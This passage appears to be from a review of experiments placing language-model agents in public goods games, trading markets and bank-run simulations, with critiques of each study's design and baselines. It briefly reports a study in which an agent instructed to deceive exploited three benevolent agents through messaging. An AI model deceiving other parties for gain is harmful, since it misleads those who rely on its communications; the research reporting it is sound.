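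The results for groups are easier to interpret. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds in groups of four. Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents kept giving and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then gave less and o1 somewhat more, and in evenly mixed groups the share of agents that gave fell from 57.5 percent to below 50. As in the forecasting markets, the agents that did better than the others in their group lowered the group's total earnings.

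In a later study, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, three of them public goods games, and found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning, size or generation did. The published cooperation rates are for the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint gain. They ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

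Newer models cooperated less than older ones among OpenAI's small models, falling from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but more among Google's Flash models, rising from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the larger models played only against simple fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played against each other. That difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, though, because even when its opponent had just cooperated, it cooperated only 2 percent of the time.

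### Contributions that don't decline

Teo used the design of Herrmann and colleagues to test one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and models with more of them are generally more capable. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, randomness of the answers, numerical precision, wording and whether the model was trained to follow instructions. Contributions rose slightly at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, and no combination reproduced the decline in contributions seen in humans.

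Bin Tareaf found much the same across several model families. Eight of the eleven open-weight models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) matched humans in the first round, contributing about half their endowment. None matched the human figure of about 15 percent in the last round. Seven models ended higher than they began, and three didn't change. The only one that declined, Qwen3-32B, fell from 15 percent to zero, so it didn't resemble people in either round. Someone who looked only at the first round would have concluded that most of these models behave like humans.

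Yet some of the agents are conditional cooperators. When Teo asked the 32-billion-parameter model how much it would give at various levels of contribution by the others, it added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token, close to the human range. Smaller models responded less. Teo concludes that the agents can respond to others but don't revise their expectations as the game goes on.

A simpler possibility is that the agents give something even when others give nothing. If every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each stays there, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Without the 4 tokens, a group with the same slope of 0.6 would give 6 in the next round, then 3.6, and so on towards zero. To tell whether the agents fail to learn or merely have a generous rule, researchers would need to simulate a whole game from the agents' stated responses and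 compare the result with their actual contributions.

### Punishment makes matters worse

Teo then let the agents punish each other at the usual rate, paying one token to remove three from another agent. The table shows average contributions in the final round with a neutral prompt.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 |
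| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |

Punishment can discourage free-riding only if free-riders receive it. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Among people, punishing high contributors can be revenge by free-riders for earlier punishment, but Teo found almost no sign of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, agents already punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

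Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points". Contributions varied, but not in a consistent order, and Teo attributes their fall to the cost of the sanctions, not their name. The results rule out a simple aversion to a harsh word, but they don't show that cost is the reason. A useful follow-up would have a program punish only the lowest contributor in each round. If contributions then rose, the agents would be responsive to punishment but bad at choosing whom to punish.

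The pattern extends beyond Qwen 2.5. Bin Tareaf compared nine models with and without punishment, and in four of them final contributions were significantly lower with punishment, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

This seems to conflict with the results of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose most generous models nearly always chose the group with sanctions. But those agents picked their own group, so agents that were going to contribute anyway may have preferred that one. They could also give rewards as well as punishments, and mostly gave rewards. Teo and Bin Tareaf imposed punishment on agents that hadn't chosen it, which better tests the effect of punishment. But their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might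 punish more sensibly.

### One-word messages

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four agents, each running on a different model, played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6. When each agent could send the others one word before choosing in each round, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment, but average earnings over the game fell from 184 to 128 tokens.

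Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. But exploitation only moves tokens between players, and higher contributions raise the group's average, so the loss must come from punishment. At the reported contribution rates, agents would have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if none had punished. Punishment therefore reduced earnings by about 73 tokens per agent without messages and about 158 with them. If no agent had contributed or punished, each would have earned 200 tokens, more than the average in either group.

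With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent, and Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that communication works when the incentives reward cooperation. In a group of four, however, that multiplier gives each player back exactly one token for each token they contribute, so players lose nothing by contributing and have no incentive to free-ride. The reported earnings of 480 tokens are also well below the 800 that ten rounds of full contribution should pay, so they are not evidence that the groups did as well as possible.

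Messages can also help a dishonest agent. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a related game in which four agents, all running on the small model Gemma 3 12B, choose between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning up so that apples keep growing. When one agent had instructions to deceive and the other three had instructions to be benevolent, messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.8 to 7.1 per round and lowered the others' from 2.1 to 1.4. The group's total payoff still rose slightly, so total welfare alone would not show that three of the four agents were worse off.

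### From four agents to hundreds

Asking a model for a decision in every round becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having models describe strategies in advance and turn each one into a computer program, which then played all 20 rounds. They collected 1,024 strategies each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, half written under prompts such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" and half under prompts such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". In each round, a program either contributed or didn't, and the only information it received was how many others had contributed in the previous round.

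The prompts had a large effect on contributions. Across every possible history of a short four-player game, GPT-5.4 mini's collective strategies contributed 67 percent of the time and its selfish ones 9 percent. The same prompt also produced different strategies from different models. Gemini's typical collective strategy contributed roughly only when all three other players had just done so, while Claude's and GPT's required only one other contributor. Even so, among groups made up entirely of selfish strategies, Gemini's did best, because its selfish strategies contributed more often during a game than the other models' did.

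Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each running an assistant with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After playing in several groups, each user compared results with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's setup if it had earned more. In groups of four, the population ended up with 65 percent of the possible gain. In groups of 64, it ended up with 4 percent, and 89 percent of users had selfish assistants.

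This is partly because small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators. If half the population is cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will be made up only of cooperators, and such a group will earn more than the others and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of cooperators.

But agents in the larger groups also had a much weaker incentive to contribute. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so a contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of four and about 3 percent in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the incentive. Raising the multiplier to 32 in the group of 64 would separate them by keeping the return at one half. A fixed multiplier may still be realistic for resources whose benefits are divided among more people as a group grows.

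### Why the studies disagree

DeepSeek V3 behaved very differently in two experiments. Li and Shirado gave it a single all-or-nothing choice, and it contributed in only 23 of 100 trials. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had it play 15 rounds in which it could contribute any amount and had the prospect of rewards. It contributed 14 of 20 tokens on average and never 5 or fewer. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so calling DeepSeek V3 cooperative or selfish makes little sense without describing the setup.

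Even with identical instructions, Bin Tareaf's eleven models ended anywhere from zero to full contribution. Cooperation also changes between model generations, but the direction can differ by developer. In Affonso's results, it rose at one and fell at another. The finding that reasoning models free-ride comes mainly from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so applying it to current models without testing them would be a mistake.

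The length of the game affects only some models' behavior. The largest model Teo tested gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds, as theory suggests it should. Smaller models did not respond to the difference, and even the largest generally kept giving when the prompt announced the final round. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. An average over all rounds would hide Gemini's final-round drop, which its partners would discover only in that round.

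A more basic difference between prompts is whether they tell the agent to want tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou told each agent that its sole objective was to maximize its own score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately stated no goal, though their main patterns also largely held with a reworded prompt. Teo's neutral prompt stated no goal either. A person in the laboratory wants the money, so contributing is a sacrifice. An AI agent with no stated goal hasn't been asked to care about the tokens it gives up, and its contribution may reflect generosity, a guess about what the researcher wants, or just a habit of choosing the middle of a range. If the prompt tells the agent to maximize its own earnings, contributing in a one-shot game is a mistake by that standard, even if it helps the group.

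The outcome also depends on how much agents can see of each other's past choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent saw a summary of the group's last result, and the researchers varied how many of the other agents' past choices it could also see. The groups did best when agents saw none of these choices. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to imitation, which spreads free-riding once some agents start. They tested only one small model, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing studies that show agents different amounts of history.

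A search found no published public goods results for models released in the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time overall, but 91 percent with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. That looks more like conditional cooperation than like o1's free-riding. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the newer models GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 chose how to divide credits and tasks with another AI system. GPT Sol 5.6 was more willing to give up tasks it preferred when its actions were public. If that carries over to public goods games, the newest models' contributions may depend as much on whether the agents know others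 can see them as on the multiplier.

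## Do AI investors follow the crowd or start runs?

An investor's best choice often depends on what others know or are about to do, unlike in a one-round public goods game, where keeping the money usually pays best whatever the others do. A trader who sees several others buy may conclude that they know something, and an investor who expects others to pull out of a fund has a reason to leave first. Researchers at central banks have tested AI agents in both situations. When copying other traders would have been profitable, the agents rarely did it unless the prompt told them to. In a fund exposed to runs, language-model agents disagreed about whether to leave, while simpler learning programs acted together, sometimes leaving a sound fund.

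### When copying others pays

In the herding experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0, so a trader who knows nothing else should value the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. A computer sets the price, and traders act one at a time. Each trader sees the earlier trades but not the other traders' signals.

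Suppose the first two traders bought, which suggests that both had white signals, and the third trader has a blue signal. The blue signal cancels one of the white ones, so the asset is worth about 70 to the third trader. Whether the third trader should buy depends on how the computer has changed the price.

| How the price responds to trades | Price after two purchases | Value after a blue signal | Value after a white signal | Best choice |
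|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 70 | 93 | Buy either way |
| Cautiously | 58 | 69 | 92 | Buy either way |
| Fully | 84 | 70 | 93 | Follow the signal |

If the price stays at 50, the third trader should ignore the blue signal and buy. Everyone after them should also buy, whatever their own signal, so later purchases reveal nothing new. Economists call this an information cascade. Even if the asset is worthless, there is a 9 percent chance that the first two signals are both white, in which case everyone buys it.

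When the price responds fully to earlier trades, it already reflects what they revealed, so ignoring one's own signal is always a mistake. In the cautious version, the computer sets the price as if there were only a 15 percent chance that any news had arrived and most trades were random. Traders with a signal know that there is news, so they learn more from earlier trades than the price reflects. This makes copying the majority profitable once the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two.

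In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran the full and cautious versions with finance professionals. Participants stated what they would do after each possible signal, so the researchers could see directly when someone ignored their signal. The professionals seldom herded when the price responded fully. They herded more in the cautious version, but less than theory predicts.

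### Agents that ignore the other traders

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each market, eight agents running on the same model traded once each, and they interacted because each trade set the price for the next agent. Hansen and Lee ran only four markets per model and price rule, the same number as with people.

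The table shows averages across the four models. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulation to estimate the human figures for trading with and against the crowd.

| Decision | People, full | AI agents, full | People, cautious | AI agents, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one color, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
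| Traded with the crowd either way | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd either way | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| No trade either way | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Other | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call following the signal "rational", which is accurate only for the full version. In the cautious version, copying would have been more profitable in 37 percent of the agents' decisions, but no agent copied. People made the same mistake in a less extreme form, herding profitably in about 4 percent of decisions when they could have done so in nearly 40 percent. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a review of many such experiments, which found that people generally rely on their own signals more than they should.

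Their written explanations suggest that this is because the agents often ignored earlier trades. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the agent valued the asset from its own signal alone. Hansen and Lee describe one cautious market in which the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent calculated that the asset would be worth 30 if its signal was blue, and planned to sell in that case. Given the earlier trades, the asset would have been worth 83 even with a blue signal.

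This habit explains much of the difference between the two versions. An agent that values the asset at either 30 or 70 will follow its signal as long as the price is between those numbers. The cautious price rises above 70 only once purchases outnumber sales by six, so such an agent nearly always follows its signal. The fully responsive price reaches 70 after one purchase, which leaves the agent no expected profit from buying. After two purchases it reaches 84, and the agent would sell whatever its signal. The 97 percent in the cautious version therefore doesn't show better judgment than the 61 percent in the full version.

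The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. In the full version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 percent of decisions, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in less than 40 percent, below the human rate. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, but Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

### Telling agents when to herd

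Giving agents a persona that uses all available information to maximize its payoff changed little. When red was the good signal and green the bad one, agents in the cautious version herded in about 9 percent of decisions, mostly because of Llama 3. Herding became common only when the prompt told agents, round by round, that it was optimal to follow the herd. With the original colors, this advice raised the herding rate from zero to 47 percent and expected earnings per decision from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the laboratory currency.

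This is more a test of whether agents follow advice than of whether they can learn from other traders. Some of the advice was also probably wrong. For three of the models, Hansen and Lee report that herding was optimal in 87.5 percent of decisions, which is every round after the first. But by their formulas, a single earlier trade is never enough to justify herding, so herding couldn't have been optimal in the second round. The formulas also count every trade as evidence, although the others can learn nothing from a trade by an agent that ignores its signal. The reported gain in earnings is therefore probably too large.

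Ignoring the crowd can cost a trader money but help the market, because each trade then reveals a new signal. In 100-round simulations of the cautious version, Hansen and Lee found that prices reached the asset's true value when everyone followed their signals. When everyone maximized expected profit, prices typically reached it faster, but in a few markets they ended up far from it because wrong signals had started a cascade.

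The simulations also favored AI agents over people, but they assumed that agents would keep making the same mix of decisions for 100 rounds. Agents that never value the asset above 70 would start selling once the price passed 70, keeping the price well below 100.

### Herding without a price

Agents aren't reluctant to copy in every task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents.

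All 13 models changed their recommendations when they saw these counts. The average shift in the group's choices, compared with those of agents who saw no counts, was about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order and four times when the most popular came first. Reasoning models shifted less than others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. The human comparison is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents only read lyrics.

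The two results are compatible. Most of the asset traders calculated a value from the numerical signal they were given. The song agents had to choose from 48 titles before reading any lyrics, so they had little else to go on besides the counts.

In both experiments, agents reacted to choices that other agents had made. Some herding tests instead show a single agent an invented summary of others' choices, which measures how suggestible the agent is but not how a group behaves. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reworked one such test as a live discussion, and the herding shrank or disappeared. The new version also removed the explicit summary of the majority's view, so live interaction may not be the only reason.

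### Why a sound fund can suffer a run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to redeem their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1 immediately. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

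2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments.

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody redeems, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if they expect the others to stay, and redeem if they expect a run. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, although everyone would be better off if they all stayed. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above it, staying is best.

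### Two kinds of AI investor

Anand and colleagues filled the 30 seats with either language-model agents or much simpler programs that learn by trial and error (Q-learning). Each program kept an estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ. After every round, it moved the estimate for its latest choice a tenth of the way towards what it had just earned. The programs had no access to the payment formula, but they played 500,000 rounds together.

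The AI investors all ended up redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin would switch from redeeming to staying at the same point.

The language-model agents, all running on DeepSeek R1, received the formula and answered once. They agreed when θ was low or high enough to make one choice clearly best. In between, some redeemed and others stayed. According to their written reasoning at θ = 0.55, agents stayed if they expected the others to settle on the best outcome for everyone, and redeemed if they expected a run, thought both choices equally likely, or wanted to avoid the worst case. They disagreed even though they had identical prompts and a temperature of zero, which should make a model's answers nearly identical. Fewer redeemed when the prompt described an abstract choice between two actions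 instead of a fund.

In another version, θ was the probability that the fund would pay anything to investors who stayed. The average payment was the same as before, and the language-model agents' decisions barely changed. But the learning programs now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, a level at which staying pays more on average even if everyone else leaves.

This happens because each time the fund defaults, a program that stayed lowers its estimate for staying by a tenth. At θ = 0.85, six defaults in a row lower an estimate of 1.70 to below 1, the amount that redeeming always pays. The program then rarely stays, so it has little chance to correct its low estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

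Results for one kind of AI investor are therefore a poor basis for predicting how the other will behave. The learning programs agreed with one another, but they could all abandon a sound fund. The language-model agents judged the risk correctly but differed in what they expected the others to do.

Private information helped the language-model agents agree on how investors would behave. When each received only its own estimate of θ, off by up to 0.05, all of them reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimate was below some threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. The theory implies that 21 or 22 should redeem on average, so one run with 16 is only a rough match. Some agents recognized the problem as a standard one in game theory, so they may have already known the solution.

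The comparison between the two kinds of investor isn't quite fair, because the learning programs practiced together for half a million rounds, while the language-model agents answered in separate requests and never saw what the others did. The agents' answers show whether 30 separately formed expectations were consistent with each other, but not how a run builds as investors watch others leave.

### Runs that agents can watch

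*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested for bank runs with one bank and 15 AI depositors over twelve rounds. All depositors in a trial used the same model, and each saw the bank's finances as of the previous round. Withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which weakened it for the remaining depositors. Across seven recent models, the bank failed in 77 percent of trials, and with four of the models it failed every time. In a related game, in which investors had to pledge money before a project could start, only 23 percent of trials failed. Investors who waited in that game didn't reduce what the others already had.

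The bank's failure rate is hard to interpret on its own, because Fu and colleagues chose its finances so that it could either survive or fail. The agents also stated a probability of withdrawing, and a program used it to draw each decision at random. A depositor who states only 10 percent in every round has a 72 percent chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds. Some of the runs may therefore have started because the random draws turned mild caution into withdrawals. Asking the agents for a definite choice instead would show how many runs started this way.

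Some agents withdraw their money even when it is insured. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) describes a simulation based on the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In it, 81 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, as did 35 percent of insured depositors, even though withdrawals by others did not put their money at risk.

Fu and colleagues also let depositors form a coalition whose members committed to leaving their money in the bank and could see how much the others had committed. The bank's failure rate fell from 77 to 26 percent. The coalition worked better than having the bank pay depositors to stay, partly because more depositors committed early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank.

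## Does the outcome come from the agents or from the rules?

In the bank-run experiment, some failures may have come from the program that turned the depositors' stated probabilities into withdrawals, rather than from the depositors. Any market experiment raises the same doubt, because both the rules and the traders shape the result. Economists have a crude way to separate the two: they fill the market with programs that bid at random and see how much of the result remains. A double auction stays nearly as efficient, but its prices no longer settle. Programs that bid only slightly less randomly can produce bubbles. Efficiency in an AI market is therefore weak evidence that the agents are intelligent, and a bubble is weak evidence that they have human-like psychology.

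### Traders that bid at random

In 1993, the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder ran double auctions with what they called zero-intelligence traders. On its turn, a buyer with value *v* bids a random amount between zero and *v*, and a seller with cost *c* asks a random amount between *c* and some maximum price *m*. If the new offer meets the best one on the other side, the two trade at the price of the earlier offer. The program then deletes all other offers, and the remaining traders draw new ones. These traders don't remember, learn or seek profit, yet they collected close to 100 percent of the possible gains, about as much as people do.

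The reason is that traders with more to gain are more likely to trade. The chance that one random bid meets one random ask is

(*v* − *c*)² / (2*v*(*m* − *c*))

With the cards from Smith's first test and a maximum price of $4.00, a buyer who values a unit at $3.25 and a seller whose cost is $0.75 have a 30 percent chance of trading on a single random bid and ask. A $2.25 buyer and a $1.75 seller have a chance of about 2 percent, and a pair that would lose money together can't trade. Some waste remains because a $1.75 buyer, whom an efficient market would leave out, has a 9 percent chance of trading with the $0.75 seller and sometimes gets a unit that someone else values more.

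Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's rules produce the efficiency, regardless of how intelligent the traders are. Sunder still held in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022) that the gains appear to be "embedded in the rules and structure of markets". Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that one of the supposed rules is really a trait of the traders. Gode and Sunder's random buyers never bid more than the good is worth to them, but no real market could enforce this limit, because its organizers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer. When Gode and Sunder removed the limit, the outcome was no longer efficient. The result therefore depends on both the rules and the traders' refusal to trade at a loss.

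AI agents get their refusal to trade at a loss from the prompt. In the market of Struski and colleagues, the exchange would have accepted a loss-making offer, but the instructions told every agent never to make one. An agent that obeyed this instruction already had the only restraint that a random trader needs.

### Efficient trades at unsettled prices

Gode and Sunder also claimed that random traders' prices converge to equilibrium, but *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this holds only for some supply and demand schedules. If the schedules are mirror images, prices above equilibrium balance those below it, and the average is close to equilibrium. Otherwise the average can be far from equilibrium, and Cliff and Bruten could predict the difference from the probabilities alone.

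In Smith's fourth test, every seller's cost equaled the equilibrium price. If sellers chose prices at random but never went below cost, the average price would be above equilibrium, but people reached equilibrium once Smith paid them.

Even where random traders' average price is right, their individual prices don't settle. Gjerstad and Shachat report that the standard deviation of prices within a period was typically 8.53 among random traders and 1.70 among people. Random traders also start every round from scratch, so they don't improve with practice.

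Traders need only a little learning to improve on this. Cliff and Bruten gave each trader a profit margin that it adjusts as it trades. The trader raises the margin after seeing a trade at a better price than its own, and lowers it when it is pricing itself out of the market. Groups of these "zero-intelligence-plus" traders came much closer to the human results. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes a 2001 experiment at IBM in which they also beat human traders in the same market.

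Struski and colleagues used mirror-image supply and demand schedules in their AI double auctions, so random traders would also have averaged close to the $2.00 equilibrium price. We can therefore learn little about the models from average prices near equilibrium. The spread of GPT-5.4 mini's prices narrowed steadily from round to round, which is better evidence because traders without memory couldn't produce that pattern.

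To judge efficiency, we would need to know how much random traders earn under the same schedules and rules. Struski and colleagues don't report this figure, so their results lack the most useful comparison. A figure from another market is a poor substitute, because the efficiency of random traders can depend heavily on a single detail of the rules. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) changed one such detail of Gode and Sunder's procedure in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*. In their simulations with 200 traders, efficiency averaged 91 percent when every trade cleared the unfilled offers and let the traders who had made them draw again, and 50 percent when each trader could make only one offer. The worst run under the first rule was more efficient than the best run under the second.

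The AI agents had about 14 chances each to make a new offer, which resembles the first rule more than the second. If random traders would earn around 90 percent there too, then GPT-5.4 mini's best round was no better than chance, and the two larger models did worse than chance. A score below the random baseline means that something the agents did prevented trades that random bidding would have completed. The most likely cause is their habit of improving offers by one cent, since a random bid usually moves by much more. Struski and colleagues have published their code, so checking what random traders would earn only requires replacing the language model with a random number generator.

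A random baseline is just as useful in the public goods game. A program that picks its contribution at random gives half its endowment on average in every round. Several open-weight models also started by giving about half, and their contributions didn't decline. The average alone can't show whether these models were being generous or choosing at random.

Markets where people do well and random traders do badly would test AI agents better. LiCalzi and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues in which new supply and demand keep arriving during trading.

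### Bubbles from nearly random traders

Gode and Sunder's programs never pay more than a good is worth to them, so they can't take part in a share-price bubble without changes. *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2003) adapts them to one of the declining-value markets that Smith, Suchanek and Williams ran in 1988. Nine traders exchange shares for 15 periods. A share pays an average dividend of 12 cents per period and $1.80 at the end, so its value falls from $3.60 in the first period to $1.92 in the last.

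On each turn, chance decides whether a program buys or sells. Its offer is roughly

0.85 × last period's average price + 0.15 × a random price

where the random price lies between zero and about four times the share's current value. A program can't spend cash or sell shares that it doesn't have, but nothing stops it from overpaying. The probability that it acts as a buyer falls from about one half at the start to about one quarter in the last period, which gives it a crude sense that the end is coming.

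These rules are enough to produce the hump shape of human bubbles. The first period has no earlier price, so the programs use zero in its place, and prices start 69 percent below value. The random part of the offers averages about twice the share's value, which pulls the price up each period until it passes the value. The random part shrinks as the value declines, and sellers come to outnumber buyers, so the price eventually starts to fall.

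Duffy and Ünver chose the numbers in these rules to match human prices and trading volume, so the good fit to both is unsurprising. More impressively, the programs also reproduced a pattern the two researchers hadn't tried to match. When bids outnumbered asks, the price tended to rise in the next period, by about as much as in two of the three human sessions. So the same relationship among Ouyang and Sui's AI traders needn't reflect human-like thinking.

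About a third of the programs' trades were at prices above the most the share could pay. These programs have no plans and no opinion about other traders, so they could not have been hoping to resell, although an observer might conclude that about people who traded this way.

The programs overpay because Duffy and Ünver allow random prices of up to four times the asset's value. With a limit of twice the value, prices would eventually approach the value. The simulation therefore shows that a bubble can form without speculation. People and AI agents may still speculate, but a price chart alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

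Running the same market several times with the same AI agents, and letting them keep their notes between markets, could show whether their bubbles shrink with experience, as human bubbles usually do. The programs' bubbles would return at full size, because the programs carry nothing over from one market to the next.

### Twenty copies of one model

If twenty agents trade for thirty rounds, they submit 600 sets of orders but produce only one series of prices. All the agents see the same prices, and their orders help determine the next price, so a single high bid in the second round can affect all later orders and prices. The whole market therefore counts as one independent observation, however many decisions the agents make in it. Henning and colleagues ran three single-model markets for each model, which gives them three independent observations per model, even though sixty agents took part.

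This is also true of human markets, but copies of a model create a further problem because they are so alike. Twenty people differ in education, temperament and experience, whereas twenty copies have the same parameters and usually the same prompt, and differ only in the randomness of their answers and in what has happened to them in the market.

Copies of some models act more alike than copies of others. In one test in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), none of the eight agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 staked anything in any round, so seven of them added no information beyond the first. In another test, eight agents running on Kimi K3 had returns from −15.7 to 25.0 percent. Researchers therefore have to measure whether copies act alike or independently, rather than assume either.

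Running more markets with one model gives a better estimate of how that model behaves but little evidence about other models. Ten runs with GPT-5.4 under one prompt are only one case for a claim about AI agents in general. Supporting such a claim requires testing many models, and even those may resemble each other too closely to be independent cases.

### Do more capable models share their errors?

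Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, calculate what resemblance does to a group. In their setup, part of each agent's trading pushes the price towards the asset's value. The rest has some variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents in this remaining part is ρ. For *N* agents, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *N*)

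If the agents are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and using twenty of them reduces the variance to a twentieth of a single agent's. If ρ is 0.5, twenty agents reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones would. Adding more barely helps, because the part of the variance due to correlation doesn't depend on the number of agents.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, on its own. Ross and colleagues averaged the five answers, subtracted what a linear fit to the gap between price and value predicted, and compared the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

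These remaining parts were more alike when the two models in a pair did better on general benchmarks. Capability explained roughly half of the differences in similarity between pairs, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Of a single model's variance of 0.021, 0.010 was shared. By that estimate, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones, so buying models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to.

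The statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each of the seven models appears in six of the pairs. The remaining parts are also not necessarily errors, since they include sensible reactions to price movements and analysts' opinions. Capable models might share these reactions because they all responded to the same useful information. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this. They cite more direct evidence of shared errors from a study of more than 350 language models, which found about 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers.

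Their title also claims more than the correlation can show. The risk to the group depends on both ρ and σ², and a better model might have a higher correlation but smaller deviations. Ross and colleagues report the combined figure for all seven models but don't report how it changes with capability.

They then ran simulated markets in which AI agents traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90, and the agents received a noisy signal of it. The price followed the value more closely as they replaced more of the random programs with AI agents. Agreement between the agents helped here because their shared view of the value was true.

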